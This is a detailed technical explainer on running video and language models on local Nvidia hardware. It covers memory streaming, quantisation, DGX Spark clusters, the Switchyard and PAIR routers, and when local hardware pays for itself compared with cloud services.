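A PC can keep part of a video model in system memory and copy it to the graphics card when needed. ComfyUI calls this weight streaming. The slowdown depends on how long the card spends calculating between copies.

According to Nvidia's guide to LTX-2, an RTX 5090 generates a four-second 720p clip in about 25 seconds, but an eight-second clip takes three minutes because it no longer fits in the card's 32 GB of memory. Even if all the work grew with the square of the clip's length, the longer clip should take only about 100 seconds, so streaming probably added at least 80 seconds.

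Cosmos 3 Nano is a more extreme case, since its transformer alone takes up 30.3 GB at 16-bit precision and an RTX 5070 has only 12 GB of memory. Nvidia (2026) released software in the autumn that sends the model to the card one block of layers at a time. The card runs all 36 blocks at each of the 35 steps, which makes 1,260 block runs per clip. If there is room, the software copies the next block while the card works on the current one. It also processes the prompt only once and reuses the result at every step.

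At 720p, a clip of just under eight seconds took 2,624.9 seconds (nearly 44 minutes) and used at most 9.94 GiB of the card's memory. TechRepublic's *Nvidia Cosmos 3 Nano on RTX 5070* (2026) gives the same time, but takes it from Nvidia's result. Nvidia's test PCs all had about 128 GB of system memory. Nvidia says this isn't a measured minimum, so a PC with less may also work.

Copying was probably not the main reason for the long wait. Each step took about 75 seconds, while a fast PCIe 5.0 connection, which links the card to the rest of the PC, could transfer the entire transformer in about half a second. An RTX 5090 needed 1,016.7 seconds (about 17 minutes) for the same clip. That is 40 times as long as the card took to make LTX-2's four-second clip. The Cosmos clip was twice as long and used 35 steps instead of 20, but these differences can't account for the whole gap. The choice of model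 can evidently matter more than any single speed-up.

H3 can also run on smaller cards. Atlas Cloud, which sells access to AI models, says the smallest set of files that can run it is 42.5 GB, down from 123.6 GB at full precision. It cites ComfyUI as saying that a 12 GB card is enough with offloading, but doesn't say how long a clip takes to generate.

### Generating a small video and enlarging it

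Halving a video's width and height cuts the number of tokens to a quarter and the attention computation to a sixteenth. Many users therefore generate a small clip, check it and then enlarge it.

Nvidia's RTX Video upscaler enlarges finished clips to 4K. Fukuyama says that other upscalers take minutes for a ten-second clip and that Nvidia's is 30 times as fast as popular local alternatives. An upscaler can sharpen edges, but it doesn't use the prompt and can only estimate small lettering or other details missing from the original.

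LTX-2.5, made by Lightricks, can generate a small clip and then refine an enlarged version of its latent. In an example from the model card, *LTX 2.5*, the model first generates 121 frames at 960 × 544 pixels. A separate network then doubles the latent's width and height, and the main model removes some added noise at the larger size, guided by the prompt.

If each token covers 32 × 32 pixels and eight frames, the small version has 8,160 tokens and the large one 32,640. Eight steps on the large version would process about 261,000 tokens. Eight steps on the small version and, say, three on the large one would process about 163,000, or 38% fewer. The reduction in attention computation would be greater.

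### Combining the methods

H3's operation counts give a rough idea of the combined effect of these methods. The table assumes that an RTX PRO 6000 makes a ten-second clip and reaches 200 trillion operations per second, or 40% of its 16-bit peak. FastVideo's times imply that the original H3 reached about the same share of peak on a B200. Each row adds one change to the previous row.

| Change | Time per pass | All passes |
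|---|---|---|
| Original H3: 16 bits, 49 passes | 30 s | 25 min |
| 4 passes | 30 s | 2 min |
| 90% sparse attention | 14 s | 54 s |
| NVFP4, with linear layers three times as fast | 6 s | 23 s |
| Half the width and height | 1 s | 4 s |

NVFP4 would also reduce the 20 billion parameters needed for each pass from 40 GB to about 11 GB. The text encoder would take another 18 GB in the same format. A PC could load the encoder first, move it to system memory once it has processed the prompt, and use the card for the transformer. This swap would add very little time because it happens once per clip rather than once per step.

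After all these changes, decoding would probably take the longest. Decoding a ten-second clip took 1.2 seconds on eight B300s, so it might take tens of seconds on a single workstation card. Generating a smaller picture would also shorten decoding, but upscaling the picture would add some time.

Actual generation is likely to be slower. Sparse attention and NVFP4 rarely reach their theoretical speeds, and in August FastVideo had only planned an NVFP4 version of FastH3. FastH3's developers trained it for 768p, so its quality at half that size is uncertain.

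### LTX-2.5 and its diffusion decoder

LTX-2.5 has a transformer with 22 billion parameters and a text encoder based on Google's Gemma 4 12B. Its distilled version takes eight steps. Van Weelie (2026) reports in *LTX releases LTX-2.5* that organisations with under $10 million in annual recurring revenue can use LTX-2.5 for free.

According to ComfyUI, the model first lays out movement and composition in a latent that compresses time eightfold. It also generates detailed keyframes, with more for complex scenes, and renders the final video from both. Generation time may therefore depend on the clip's content as well as its size.

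Users can choose between two decoders. The conventional one turns the latent directly into pixels. The new diffusion decoder starts from noise and removes it using the latent as a guide, which lets it fill in plausible skin texture or lettering lost in compression. Lightricks describes it as better but heavier. Both accept the same latent, as *LTX 2.5 Diffusers* explains, so a user can preview a clip with the fast conventional decoder and use the diffusion decoder for the final version.

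The whole LTX-2.5 model is too large for most gaming cards. *LTX-2.5 FP8 + NVFP4 Quantized Weights*, the notes for a compressed version, estimates that the model takes 32.5 GB with the transformer in FP8 and the text encoder in NVFP4. That is slightly more memory than an RTX 5090 has, not counting what the calculations need. Moving the 7.4 GB text encoder off the card after use would make room. LTX gives 16 GB of memory as the minimum, but a card that size would need offloading or a smaller format.

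Nvidia attributes the 20% speed gain and 40% memory saving on the RTX PRO 6000 to NVFP4, FastVideo and changes to ComfyUI, but doesn't say what baseline it used. Converting only the transformer from 16 bits to NVFP4 would reduce the combined size of the model's parts from about 72 GB to 41 GB, which roughly matches the memory saving. The speed gain is surprisingly small for NVFP4. Decoding and text encoding may take up much of the time, since the distilled model needs only eight steps. On an RTX 5090, lower memory use could matter more because it might make streaming unnecessary.

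In *LTX-2.5 distilled NVFP4 fails in ComfyUI*, a user reports that generation with the official NVFP4 file stopped with an error in ComfyUI's own template.

LTX's fastest published result is 6.8 seconds to generate a ten-second 720p clip, but LTX measured it on two GB200 data-centre chips, so it is a poor guide to speed on a PC. The closest PC figure is Nvidia's 25 seconds for a four-second clip on an RTX 5090, using the older LTX-2.

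There is no good independent comparison of quality either. LTX automatically counted visible faults in videos made from 98 prompts. Its cloud versions, LTX-2.5 Pro and Fast, scored 0.28 and 0.39 (lower is better), and MiniMax scored 0.46. In LTX's blind comparisons, viewers preferred LTX-2.5 in 67% of pairings and MiniMax-H3 in 50%. van Weelie notes that LTX didn't disclose how many people took part and that nobody else had reproduced the results. The fault scores may not apply to the downloadable model, especially if the user compresses it or chooses the lighter decoder.

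### Wan-Animate-2 and the comparison with Apple

Users give Wan-Animate-2 a picture of a character and a video of someone whose movements or speech the character should imitate. The character can be a person, a cartoon or an animal.

Nvidia compares the model's speed on its cards with that on an Apple M3 Ultra, but two versions of the figures exist:

| Card | Nvidia's page | IT Brief, 13 August |
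|---|---|---|
| RTX PRO 6000 | 26 times | – |
| RTX 5090 | 22 times | 26 times |
| RTX PRO 5000 | – | 16 times |

Tarre attributes the IT Brief figures to Nvidia, which may have corrected its page later. Both versions are plausible because the more powerful card is faster in both. Neither includes the resolution, the number of steps or the number format, so the figures can't be used to predict how long a clip will take.

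The gap is still much larger than the difference in memory bandwidth. Bandwidth alone would make the RTX 5090 only 2.2 times as fast as the M3 Ultra, which has 819 GB/s. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from faster arithmetic and software that Nvidia helped to tune. Apple has since released the M5 Ultra, so the comparison doesn't show how Nvidia's cards perform against a current Mac.

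## Running models too large for one graphics card

The three largest of the ten models Nvidia presented in August are Laguna S 2.1, Inkling-Small and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which have 118 to 284 billion parameters. Even at four bits per parameter, none of them fits on an RTX 5090. Nvidia recommends the DGX Spark or the DGX Station for these models, and linking several machines for even larger ones.

A model can use most of the DGX Spark's 128 GB of shared memory. On the DGX Station, a model too large for the 252 GB of fast memory can also use the main processor's 496 GB, which is much slower.

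### The memory arithmetic

NVFP4 uses 4.5 bits per parameter, including its scales, so a model's size in gigabytes is its parameter count in billions times 4.5 ÷ 8.

| Model | Size at 4.5 bits | Memory left over |
|---|---|---|
| Laguna S 2.1 (118 billion) | 66 GB | 62 GB on one DGX Spark |
| Inkling-Small (276 billion) | 155 GB | 101 GB on two DGX Sparks, 97 GB on one DGX Station |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (284 billion) | 160 GB | 92 GB on one DGX Station |

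The KV cache and the programs have to share the remaining memory. By this count, Laguna wouldn't fit on the 64 GB version of the DGX Spark. At eight bits, Inkling-Small would need 276 GB, which is too much for two DGX Sparks or the fast memory of a DGX Station.

Real files are often larger, because some parts of a model stay in 8 or 16 bits. DeepSeek's release of V4-Flash takes up 166.9 GB. Its cache is small. *Local inference on DGX Spark* (noze, 2026) gives 9.5 KiB per token for one version, or about 10 GB for the full million-token context. With the model and that cache loaded, a DGX Station would still have about 75 GB of fast memory free.

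A single DGX Spark can also run DeepSeek-V4-Flash if the model uses fewer bits per parameter. In *Tried running DeepSeek V4 Flash-0731 at 284B on two DGX Spark units*, Morishige (2026) found that the largest practical version was 116.1 GB, or about 3.3 bits per parameter. The next larger version, at 128.2 GB, left no room for the cache.

Such heavy compression may cancel the benefit of a larger model. In *Does the code compile?*, Ivanov (2026) gave five models six programming tasks, five times each, on a machine with the DGX Spark's chip. A 91 GB two-bit version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed the tests in 25 of 30 attempts. Qwen3.8-27B, an 18 GB file, passed in 28 and typically took less than half as long. Six tasks are too few to rank the models, and Ivanov didn't run DeepSeek at four bits, so the effect of the compression is unknown.

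### Splitting by layers or within each layer

Two linked DGX Sparks have 256 GB of memory in total. Each machine stores part of the model's parameters and does the calculations that need them, so only intermediate results cross the network. They divide the work this way because the ConnectX-7 link between them carries 200 gigabits per second, or 25 GB/s, an eleventh of the speed at which each machine reads its own memory. DeepSeek-V4-Flash needs roughly 7.6 GB of parameters for each token. Sending half of that over the link would take about 150 milliseconds, while a DGX Spark could read all of it from its own memory in 28 milliseconds.

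The simpler way to divide a model is by layers. The first machine runs the first half of the layers and sends the resulting row of numbers, only tens of kilobytes per token, to the second machine, which runs the rest. The later layers can't start until the earlier ones have finished, so the machines take turns. For a single user, the two machines together still read every active parameter one after another, so the speed is about the same as on one machine with enough memory.

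Morishige's tests with llama.cpp confirm this. A two-bit version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash small enough for one DGX Spark generated 20.13 tokens per second on one machine and 19.58 on two. The three-bit version slowed from 18.02 to 17.69. Using two machines added 1.0 to 1.4 milliseconds per token, about the time needed for one or two round trips on Morishige's network at 0.7 milliseconds each. Prompt reading slowed by about 15%, because the machines have to pass on results for thousands of tokens.

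Splitting each layer across machines, called tensor parallelism, lets them work at the same time. Each machine holds part of every large matrix and calculates a partial result, and the machines must add these results together before continuing. With two machines, each reads only half the parameters for every token, so in theory the speed doubles.

This approach requires far more frequent communication between the cards. A model usually needs two exchanges per layer, so Qwen3.8-27B, with 64 layers, needs 128 per token. If each exchange carries about 5,000 numbers in 16 bits, the total is 1.3 MB per token. The link could carry that in about 0.05 milliseconds, so its bandwidth hardly matters for one user waiting for an answer. The delay in starting and completing each exchange matters much more. An 8,000-token prompt, however, requires transferring over 10 GB, so bandwidth becomes important.

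Nvidia (2026) measured the effect of these delays with Qwen3.8-27B. One DGX Spark wrote about 12 tokens per second and eight wrote 52, a speedup of 4.43 times. With standard communication software instead of a version that Nvidia had tuned for the DGX Spark, the speedup was only 3.05 times. In milliseconds per token:

| | Time per token |
|---|---|
| One DGX Spark | 83 ms |
| Eight, if the work divided perfectly | 10 ms |
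| Eight, with Nvidia's tuned software | 19 ms |
| Eight, with standard software | 27 ms |

The tuned software cut the lost time from 17 to about 8 milliseconds, or about 65 microseconds for each of the 128 exchanges. *Building a High-Speed AI Cluster with 4 DGX Spark Systems*, from OpenZeka, which sells these machines, reports a network delay of only 1 to 3 microseconds. Most of the loss therefore probably comes from software, the several steps required for an exchange among eight machines, and fixed work that doesn't shrink as the cluster grows.

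Training needs less frequent communication relative to the amount of calculation. Nvidia trained a small language model 7.79 times as fast on eight DGX Sparks as on one.

### Measured speeds on linked DGX Sparks

Morishige tested two large models on both one and two machines. *I tried running GLM-5.3-Flash 320B on 2 DGX Spark units* reports the results for GLM-5.3-Flash, a 320-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The vLLM results include speculative decoding.

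| Model and format | Machines, program and split | One request (tokens/s) | Total (tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, two bits | One, llama.cpp | 20.1 | – |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, four bits | Two, llama.cpp, by layers | 16.5 | 61.2 with 12 requests |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, original | Two, vLLM, within layers | 76.0 | 210.8 with 6 requests |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, two bits | One, llama.cpp | 17.7 | 64.0 with 8 requests |
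| GLM-5.3-Flash, NVFP4 | Two, vLLM, within layers | 26.5 | 76.2 with 8 requests |

The jump from 16.5 to 76 tokens per second for DeepSeek-V4-Flash has several causes. Speculative decoding explains part of it, but it raised llama.cpp's speed only to 20. noze cites another test that split the model within layers across two DGX Sparks, apparently without speculative decoding, and reached about 41 tokens per second. That is 2.5 times llama.cpp's 16.5, and reading on two machines at once can at most double the speed, so vLLM must also have used the hardware more efficiently.

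For GLM-5.3-Flash, the second machine raised the single-user speed by only half, partly because the NVFP4 file has far more data to read than the two-bit one. The added memory was more useful. It allowed eight users to each have a context limit of 262,000 tokens instead of 65,000, although the cache could hold only about four contexts of that length at once. Ten Japanese writing tasks took 413 seconds instead of 927, with the same number of passes.

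The high totals apply to short prompts. When six users each sent DeepSeek-V4-Flash a prompt of about 33,000 tokens, the total fell from 210.8 to 27.6 tokens per second. The model handled a single prompt of 900,000 tokens and wrote at 69 tokens per second, but it took over 14 minutes to produce the first token. noze warns that three entries in one community list of DGX Spark results pair a maximum context length with a speed that nobody had measured at that length. The same list gives 33 tokens per second for Inkling-Small, most likely on two machines.

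Results for four machines vary more. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash (official FP8) on 4× DGX Spark*, a user's post on Nvidia's forum, reports about 70 tokens per second, slightly less than Morishige got from two machines. The extra machines didn't double the speed, but the four-machine test used an older version of vLLM, so it doesn't prove they were useless.

Two forum posts on GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion parameters (40 billion active), show how much the software can affect speed. *GLM-5.2 IQ4_XS on 4× GB10* reports 6.28 tokens per second with llama.cpp. The file is about 365 GB, so each token requires reading nearly 20 GB, and machines that work on each token in turn can't exceed 14 tokens per second, however many there are. *GLM-5.2 (unpruned) @ 200K context on 4× DGX Spark* reports that vLLM reached 27 tokens per second for one request and 52.5 in total for four.

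Nvidia ran the slightly larger GLM-5.3 on eight DGX Sparks. It generated 31 tokens per second for one user with speculative decoding, and a total of 67 for eight users. That is fast enough for one person to work with, but slow for a team whose agents write long answers.

### What the Cluster Assistant automates

Someone linking DGX Sparks by hand has to configure the network on each machine, let the machines log in to one another and start matching programs on all of them. Nvidia's instructions for two machines include a long container command that names the network ports and has to run on both. Nvidia's *Configure a Multi-Node DGX Spark Cluster*, the manual for the Cluster Assistant, warns that doing this by hand takes considerable experience with scripts and terminal commands.

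The Cluster Assistant, part of the Nvidia Sync application, reduces the network setup to a few clicks. It first checks that it can reach every machine, that each one is a DGX Spark with a suitable version of the operating system, and that the user has permission to change network settings. It then detects how the cables run, configures the ports, sets up secure logins between the machines and tests the speed of the links. The user can then start a model from Sync's Model Launcher. To add or remove a machine, the user has to delete and recreate the cluster in Sync.

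According to Nvidia's *Cluster Assistant for Configuring a Multi-Node DGX Spark Cluster*, Sync doesn't schedule jobs on a shared server, so users have to install their own software for that, such as Slurm or Kubernetes.

Getting a model to run can also be harder than connecting the machines. Morishige lost about half a day to a bug that crashed llama.cpp whenever it used two worker programs, and fixed it with a code change that the project hadn't yet adopted. The official version of vLLM wouldn't start GLM-5.3-Flash on two DGX Sparks, so Morishige used a community version with an extra patch. A ready-made recipe for the model may save more time than the Cluster Assistant does.

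The assistant originally handled two to four machines. In October, Nvidia announced official support for clusters of eight, but their owners still had to set up the network themselves. Sync added support for eight on 1 December, as Delgado (2026) reports in *NVIDIA Local AI Systems Give America Private, Secure Access*. Eight machines need a network switch, a box that connects them all. Delgado says up to four can connect directly by cable, but according to the manual, which still lists four as the limit, four machines need a switch. Buyers planning a group of four may want to check this before ordering cables.

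### GLM-5.3 on two DGX Stations

Nvidia's *When One GPU Isn't Enough* (November 2026) describes how to run GLM-5.3 on two DGX Stations. The model has 753 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active, and its NVFP4 version takes up about 464 GB of the two machines' combined 504 GB of fast memory. vLLM splits each layer across the machines, which exchange partial results over a ConnectX-8 link at 400 gigabits per second. That is twice the speed of the DGX Spark's link but less than 1% of the speed of the DGX Station's fast memory.

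In a test with 80 coding conversations, the total speed peaked at 607.8 tokens per second with 16 simultaneous requests, an average of 38 each. With 32 requests it fell to 385.0, or 12 each, and an average request took over seven and a half minutes. The speed may have fallen because some requests had to wait for memory. According to a Korean summary, *GPU 한 장에 안 들어가는 GLM-5.3 753B 모델을 DGX Station 2대에 나눠* (2026), each graphics processor holds about 218 GiB of parameters. That leaves only about 18 GB for the KV cache and everything else.

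According to the summary, Nvidia calls the set-up experimental and limits the context to 98,304 tokens. Nvidia attributes this limit to the order in which vLLM reserves memory. Nvidia didn't measure accuracy on the two machines.

A single DGX Station could hold GLM-5.3 by putting the other 212 GB in its slower memory. Each token needs about 25 GB of parameters, and if the slower memory holds a proportional share of them, reading that share alone takes about 28 milliseconds. The limit would then be around 33 tokens per second without speculative decoding. *DGX Station profile* (Turland, 2026) collects early results that fit this estimate. A first attempt at running GLM-5.2 in NVFP4 on one machine reached about 25 tokens per second. A later demonstration reached 60, apparently with a version from which a developer had removed about a third of the experts. Turland didn't have the full test settings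 for either.

### A cluster or one larger machine

The table compares the hardware by fast memory and total bandwidth. A cluster can use its total bandwidth for one request only if it splits each layer of the model across its machines. The DGX Spark prices are multiples of the $4,699 list price that noze gives for February 2026. They are now too low, since even the 64 GB version starts at $4,999. The DGX Station prices are the ones Turland found in July.

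| Hardware | Fast memory | Total bandwidth | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two DGX Sparks | 256 GB | 546 GB/s | $9,400 |
| Four DGX Sparks | 512 GB | 1,092 GB/s | $18,800 |
| Eight DGX Sparks | 1,024 GB | 2,184 GB/s | $37,600, plus a switch |
| Four RTX PRO 6000 cards | 384 GB | 7,168 GB/s | $64,000, plus a computer |
| One DGX Station | 252 GB, plus 496 GB slower | 7,100 GB/s | About $97,000 to $116,500 |

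DGX Sparks are the cheapest way to get enough memory, at about $37 per gigabyte compared with roughly $170 for the RTX PRO 6000 and $400 for the DGX Station's fast memory. They are a worse value for speed, costing about as much per unit of bandwidth as a DGX Station and nearly twice as much as the RTX PRO 6000. A cluster also loses part of its bandwidth to communication.

Inkling-Small fits on either two DGX Sparks or one DGX Station. The DGX Station costs about ten times as much and can read the model 13 times as fast. A single user wouldn't see all of that gain, because fixed delays take up a larger share of the time on a faster chip. The DGX Station makes more sense for a team that keeps it busy with many requests. Four RTX PRO 6000 cards would offer the same bandwidth and more fast memory for less money, but the buyer would have to assemble and maintain a computer that can power and cool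 them.

Linking machines makes little sense when the model fits on one. Eight linked DGX Sparks generated 52 tokens per second with Qwen3.8-27B. Hessling measured about the same speed for the previous version of the model on a single RTX 5090 without speculative decoding. Running a separate copy on each of the eight DGX Sparks would generate about 96 tokens per second in total for eight users and would not require a fast network.

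The case for a cluster therefore depends on whether the larger model does better work. Ellis (2026), in *How and Why We Bought 4x DGX Sparks*, describes this choice at OpenFaaS, a small software company that already ran Qwen models on an RTX PRO 6000. Ellis found that Qwen was fast but needed careful guidance, while DeepSeek and GLM models were slower but could explore a problem largely unsupervised. The company started with two DGX Sparks and later bought two more to run larger models, a purchase Ellis calls "painful and hard to justify".

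## Sending each step to a local or a cloud model, and what it costs

NeMo Switchyard, Nvidia's open-source routing library, can send an agent's routine steps to a small local model and the hard ones to a large cloud model. The savings depend mainly on how often the small model is good enough and how accurately the router identifies those cases.

### How Switchyard chooses a model

Switchyard runs as a server between the agent and the models, or inside the agent's own program. With each request, an agent normally sends its instructions, the conversation so far and the results of its tool calls, so Switchyard can examine all of these. According to Nvidia's *Architecture*, Switchyard then converts the request to a common format, picks a model, translates the request for that model's provider and returns the answer in the format the agent expects. Sending a step to the cloud usually sends the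 conversation too, including any private data in it.

Nvidia's technical post on Switchyard describes four routers. Three of them need no training:

| Router | What it examines | How it chooses | If it can't decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM classifier | The last few turns of the conversation | Another model rates the difficulty, and easy requests go to the cheap model | Uses the strong model by default |
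| Stage router | Recent tool results, such as errors and file edits | A formula scores the agent's progress | Uses a default that the developer sets |
| Escalation router | The original request and recent messages | It starts with the cheap model and switches for good if a judge model sees lasting trouble | Stays with the cheap model |

The fourth, the prefill router, learns from past results. A small network predicts each candidate model's chance of success from the internal numbers that a language model computes while reading the prompt. The developer then decides how to weigh that chance against cost and speed. Suppose a local model has an 80% chance of success at a cost of 1 cent, and a cloud model has a 90% chance at 10 cents. The cloud model adds ten percentage points for an extra 9 cents, so it is worth using only if a success is worth more than 90 cents. Tangedipalli and Singh of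 LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, say this router is still at the research stage.

The best model overall may not be the best for every kind of task. On Terminal-Bench Hard, a set of command-line tasks, Nvidia found that DeepSeek V4 had the highest total score, but Kimi K2.6 did better on machine learning and Qwen3.5 397B on mathematics and science. A router could send each kind of task to the model that scored highest on it, though choosing those models from the same test results exaggerates the benefit if there are few tasks of each kind.

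### One coding task, turn by turn

Nvidia's *Stage-Router Routing* gives enough detail to trace a made-up task through the router. A developer asks an agent to repair a date function that fails its test. The default is Lightning, the cheap model, which runs locally. The strong model runs in the cloud. The router bases its choice on the last three turns and switches to the cloud model only if its confidence reaches 0.5.

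One full sign of trouble gives a confidence of about 0.46, which is tanh(0.5). A second sign with the same weight raises it to about 0.76, which is tanh(1).

| What has just happened | Router's reasoning | Next turn goes to |
|---|---|---|
| The developer has sent the request | No tool results yet | Local model |
| The agent has read several files but changed nothing | One sign of trouble, 0.46 | Local model |
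| The agent has run the test and got a serious error | Two signs of trouble, 0.76 | Cloud model |
| The cloud model has edited the function | The edit and the recent error roughly cancel out | Local model |
| The test has passed, and the error is more than three turns old | The work is going well | Local model |

A critical error would send the next turn to the cloud model regardless of the score. If the developer had made the cloud model the default, that model would have handled the first four turns instead of one. The choice of default can therefore affect the bill more than a small change to the threshold would.

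### When the chosen model fails

If a conversation is too long for the chosen model, Switchyard tries a fallback model once and returns an error if the text doesn't fit that one either. Developers can also assign all of an agent's subagents (helpers) to one model. If that model fails, Switchyard returns an error and doesn't try another, according to Nvidia's *Overview*. When Switchyard runs through Nvidia's Relay software, it retries up to three times by default and chooses a model again each time, according to Nvidia's *Switchyard Configuration*.

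A wrong answer is harder to catch because it looks like a normal response. The stage router detects it only if the mistake leads to errors or stalled work. The escalation router's judge checks for loops, drift and false claims of progress, but by default it waits until the third turn, according to Nvidia's *Escalation-Router Routing*. It also receives only the last 14 messages, each cut to 300 characters, so it can miss a problem that develops slowly.

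### The claim of one third of the cost

Briski reports that Switchyard kept "frontier-level accuracy" in Nvidia's internal benchmarks while cutting the cost of completing tasks to "nearly one-third of Opus 4.8 alone". Claude Opus 4.8 is a cloud model from Anthropic. Its successor, Opus 5, was already out when Nvidia made the claim.

Patience (2026), in *Who Decides Which Model Runs?*, gives approximate figures from Nvidia's chart:

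| Models | Cost | Share of the Opus-only cost |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 alone | $180 | 100% |
| Opus 4.8 and Lightning | $95 | 53% |
| The same two and two more open models | $72 | 40% |

By these figures, the cost fell to two fifths of the original $180; a third would be $60. Lightning accounted for almost 80% of the saving. The two extra models improved task completion by less than a point, and Patience concludes that a small pool of models is enough.

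Briski's text and Patience's article don't name the benchmark, the two extra models or the routing method. They also don't specify whether the costs include the router's calls to a judge or classifier. Neither gives the number of tasks, so readers can't tell whether a difference of less than a point is more than chance. Patience also objects to the baseline, because a team that cares about cost wouldn't use Opus for every step. A comparison with Lightning alone would be more useful.

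### What a more open test found

Tangedipalli and Singh (2026) made that comparison in *How many of your agent's calls actually need a frontier model?* LangChain is an Nvidia partner, but their account is far more detailed and includes results that don't favour routing. They ran 145 tasks, including customer support and incident investigation, with the escalation router. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the judge, and the router moved a task to Opus after two bad verdicts in a row.

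| Models | Tasks completed correctly | Cost of all 145 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 alone | 86.0% | $11.45 |
| Opus 4.8 and Lightning, routed | 80.0% | $3.00 |
| Lightning alone | 77.7% | $0.72 |

Routing cost 74% less than Opus but was six points less accurate. It cost four times as much as Lightning alone and was 2.3 points more accurate, but individual runs varied by 2.7 points, so Tangedipalli and Singh don't claim that it beat Lightning.

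Sending a random 28% of the tasks to Opus and the rest to Lightning should also give about 80% accuracy, for about $3.69. The router cost roughly 19% less than this random split, though variation between runs makes that difference uncertain. Most of the 74% saving came from using Opus less.

Opus handled only 7% of the calls in the routed runs but accounted for 68% of the cost. The judge accounted for another 21%. On average, an Opus call in these runs cost about 2.6 times as much as one in the Opus-only runs. These calls probably came late in long, difficult tasks, and Opus had to read the whole conversation with none of it cached. The bill varied from $2.16 to $3.61 between runs, depending on how often the router switched to Opus.

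Tangedipalli and Singh give a formula for the smallest share of turns that the cheap model must handle before routing saves money:

minimum share = judge cost ÷ (cost with the strong model alone − cost with the cheap model alone)

Here that is $0.64 ÷ $10.73, or about 6%. If the two models have similar prices, the result can exceed 100%, which means routing can't save anything. The formula is based on every turn being equally expensive, so it makes routing look better than it is when the strong model takes over mainly in long conversations.

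### Task mix and routing errors

The table uses the same prices to show how savings depend on the tasks. It assumes that each task stays with one model, easy and hard tasks cost the same, and the judge's cost is fixed. In the last two columns, the router sends one in five easy tasks and one in five hard tasks to the wrong model.

| Tasks that need Opus | Saving with a perfect router | Saving with errors | Hard tasks left to Lightning, as a share of all tasks |
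|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79% | 64% | 2% |
| 30% | 60% | 53% | 6% |
| 60% | 32% | 36% | 12% |

When most tasks are hard, the worse router saves more money because it sends many of them to a model that can't do them. A saving therefore means little without an accuracy score on tasks hard enough to show which model is better.

Several results from Nvidia's partners lack such a test. Briski lists a 27% saving "while maintaining quality" at Classmethod. Morishige (2026), in *I tried NVIDIA's new LLM routing infrastructure NeMo Switchyard*, explains that the saving came from 39 coding runs in which even the cheap model alone scored perfectly. Routing also raised the median time from 21 to 30 seconds. LiteLLM, which makes software for connecting to AI services, tested its own router on nine software bugs. Costs fell 46% and the agent fixed all nine, but it needed 205 turns instead of 112.

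The result from the coding company Cognition is more informative because its tasks were hard. Nvidia reports that routing between Opus 5 and Kimi K2.7 solved 50.6% of them, 2.8 percentage points less than Opus 5 alone, and cost 28% less. This saving is much smaller than LangChain's.

The router's own model can also be expensive. In Morishige's first set-up, Nemotron 3 Nano answered almost all of a personal agent's requests for $0.32, while classifying them with Gemini 3.5 Flash cost $0.70. Switching the classifier to DeepSeek V4 Flash cut the cost per decision to about a twelfth but raised the median delay from 2.1 to 7.2 seconds.

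A local classifier avoids the fee but may not work without training. When Morishige used a 1.7-billion-parameter model on a DGX Spark, every classification failed, and Switchyard fell back on its default model. Classmethod's *Automatically routing Slack agent requests with NeMo Switchyard* reports that an untrained Lightning chose the right category only 17.3% of the time, mostly because it failed to return a usable answer.

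### PAIR chooses a machine, not a model

In September, Nvidia released a second router, the Personal AI Router (PAIR). Once the agent has named a model, PAIR selects which of the user's computers should run it, whereas Switchyard selects the model itself.

PAIR takes over the local address an agent normally uses for Ollama or LM Studio. For each request, it looks for a computer that is awake, has the right model and isn't busy with other jobs or a game. Nvidia's *Route independent local AI requests across paired systems* also lists llama.cpp as a supported program. The computers can be Windows, Linux or Apple machines, and PAIR encrypts the traffic between them.

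PAIR runs each request on a single computer, so it can't combine the memory of several machines to run a larger model, as a DGX Spark cluster can. It helps when an agent sends many independent requests at once. In Nvidia's demonstration, five subagents sorted a household's email in 18 minutes on an RTX Spark laptop. With a DGX Spark and an RTX 5090 added, the job took 8 minutes 48 seconds. Nvidia doesn't give a time for the RTX 5090 alone. The 5090 generates text much faster than the other two and might have done nearly as well by itself.

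The two routers should also work together. Switchyard could send easy steps to PAIR's address, and PAIR could then pick a free computer.

### When local hardware pays for itself

DeepSeek-V4-Flash allows a direct comparison because Morishige has both run it on two DGX Sparks and paid for it in the cloud. The calculation uses these assumptions:

- The two machines cost $9,400, based on the list price in February 2026. The current price is probably higher.
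- Each draws 240 watts while working, the rating of its power supply. The real figure is likely to be lower.
- Electricity costs $0.18 per kilowatt-hour, an assumed household price.
- The cloud service charges $0.09 per million tokens read and $0.18 per million written, the prices Morishige listed in July.
- The machines have no resale value, and the owner's time is free.

The figures for light use come from a real bill for Morishige's personal agent, which used 2.53 million tokens over about 15 hours for $0.25. The table treats this as one day's use and assumes that the local machines need an hour to do the same work. The other rows assume nonstop use at the speeds Morishige measured. The reading speed of about 1,070 tokens per second comes from a single 900,000-token prompt.

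| Use | Cloud cost per day | Electricity per day | Time to recover $9,400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light use by one agent | $0.25 | $0.09 | About 160 years |
| Writing nonstop for one user, 76 tokens/s | $1.18 | $2.07 | Never |
| Writing nonstop for six users, 210.8 tokens/s | $3.28 | $2.07 | 21 years |
| Reading nonstop, 1,070 tokens/s | $8.32 | $2.07 | 4 years |

The last row is the most uncertain. The machines probably process shorter prompts faster, and at three times the speed they would pay for themselves in just over a year. But cloud services often charge less for text they have already processed, and agents send the same text repeatedly. The machines therefore make the most financial sense for processing a constant stream of new documents, which few individuals have.

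For light use, idle power matters too. If the two machines together drew 60 watts while idle for the other 23 hours, the electricity would cost another $0.25 a day, and the cloud would be cheaper even if the hardware were free.

A smaller model needs only one machine, but it also costs less to run in the cloud. Morishige's $0.32 bill for Nemotron 3 Nano covered 5.67 million tokens over half a day. An owner who avoided that bill every day would take about 40 years to recover the $4,700 price of one DGX Spark, not counting electricity.

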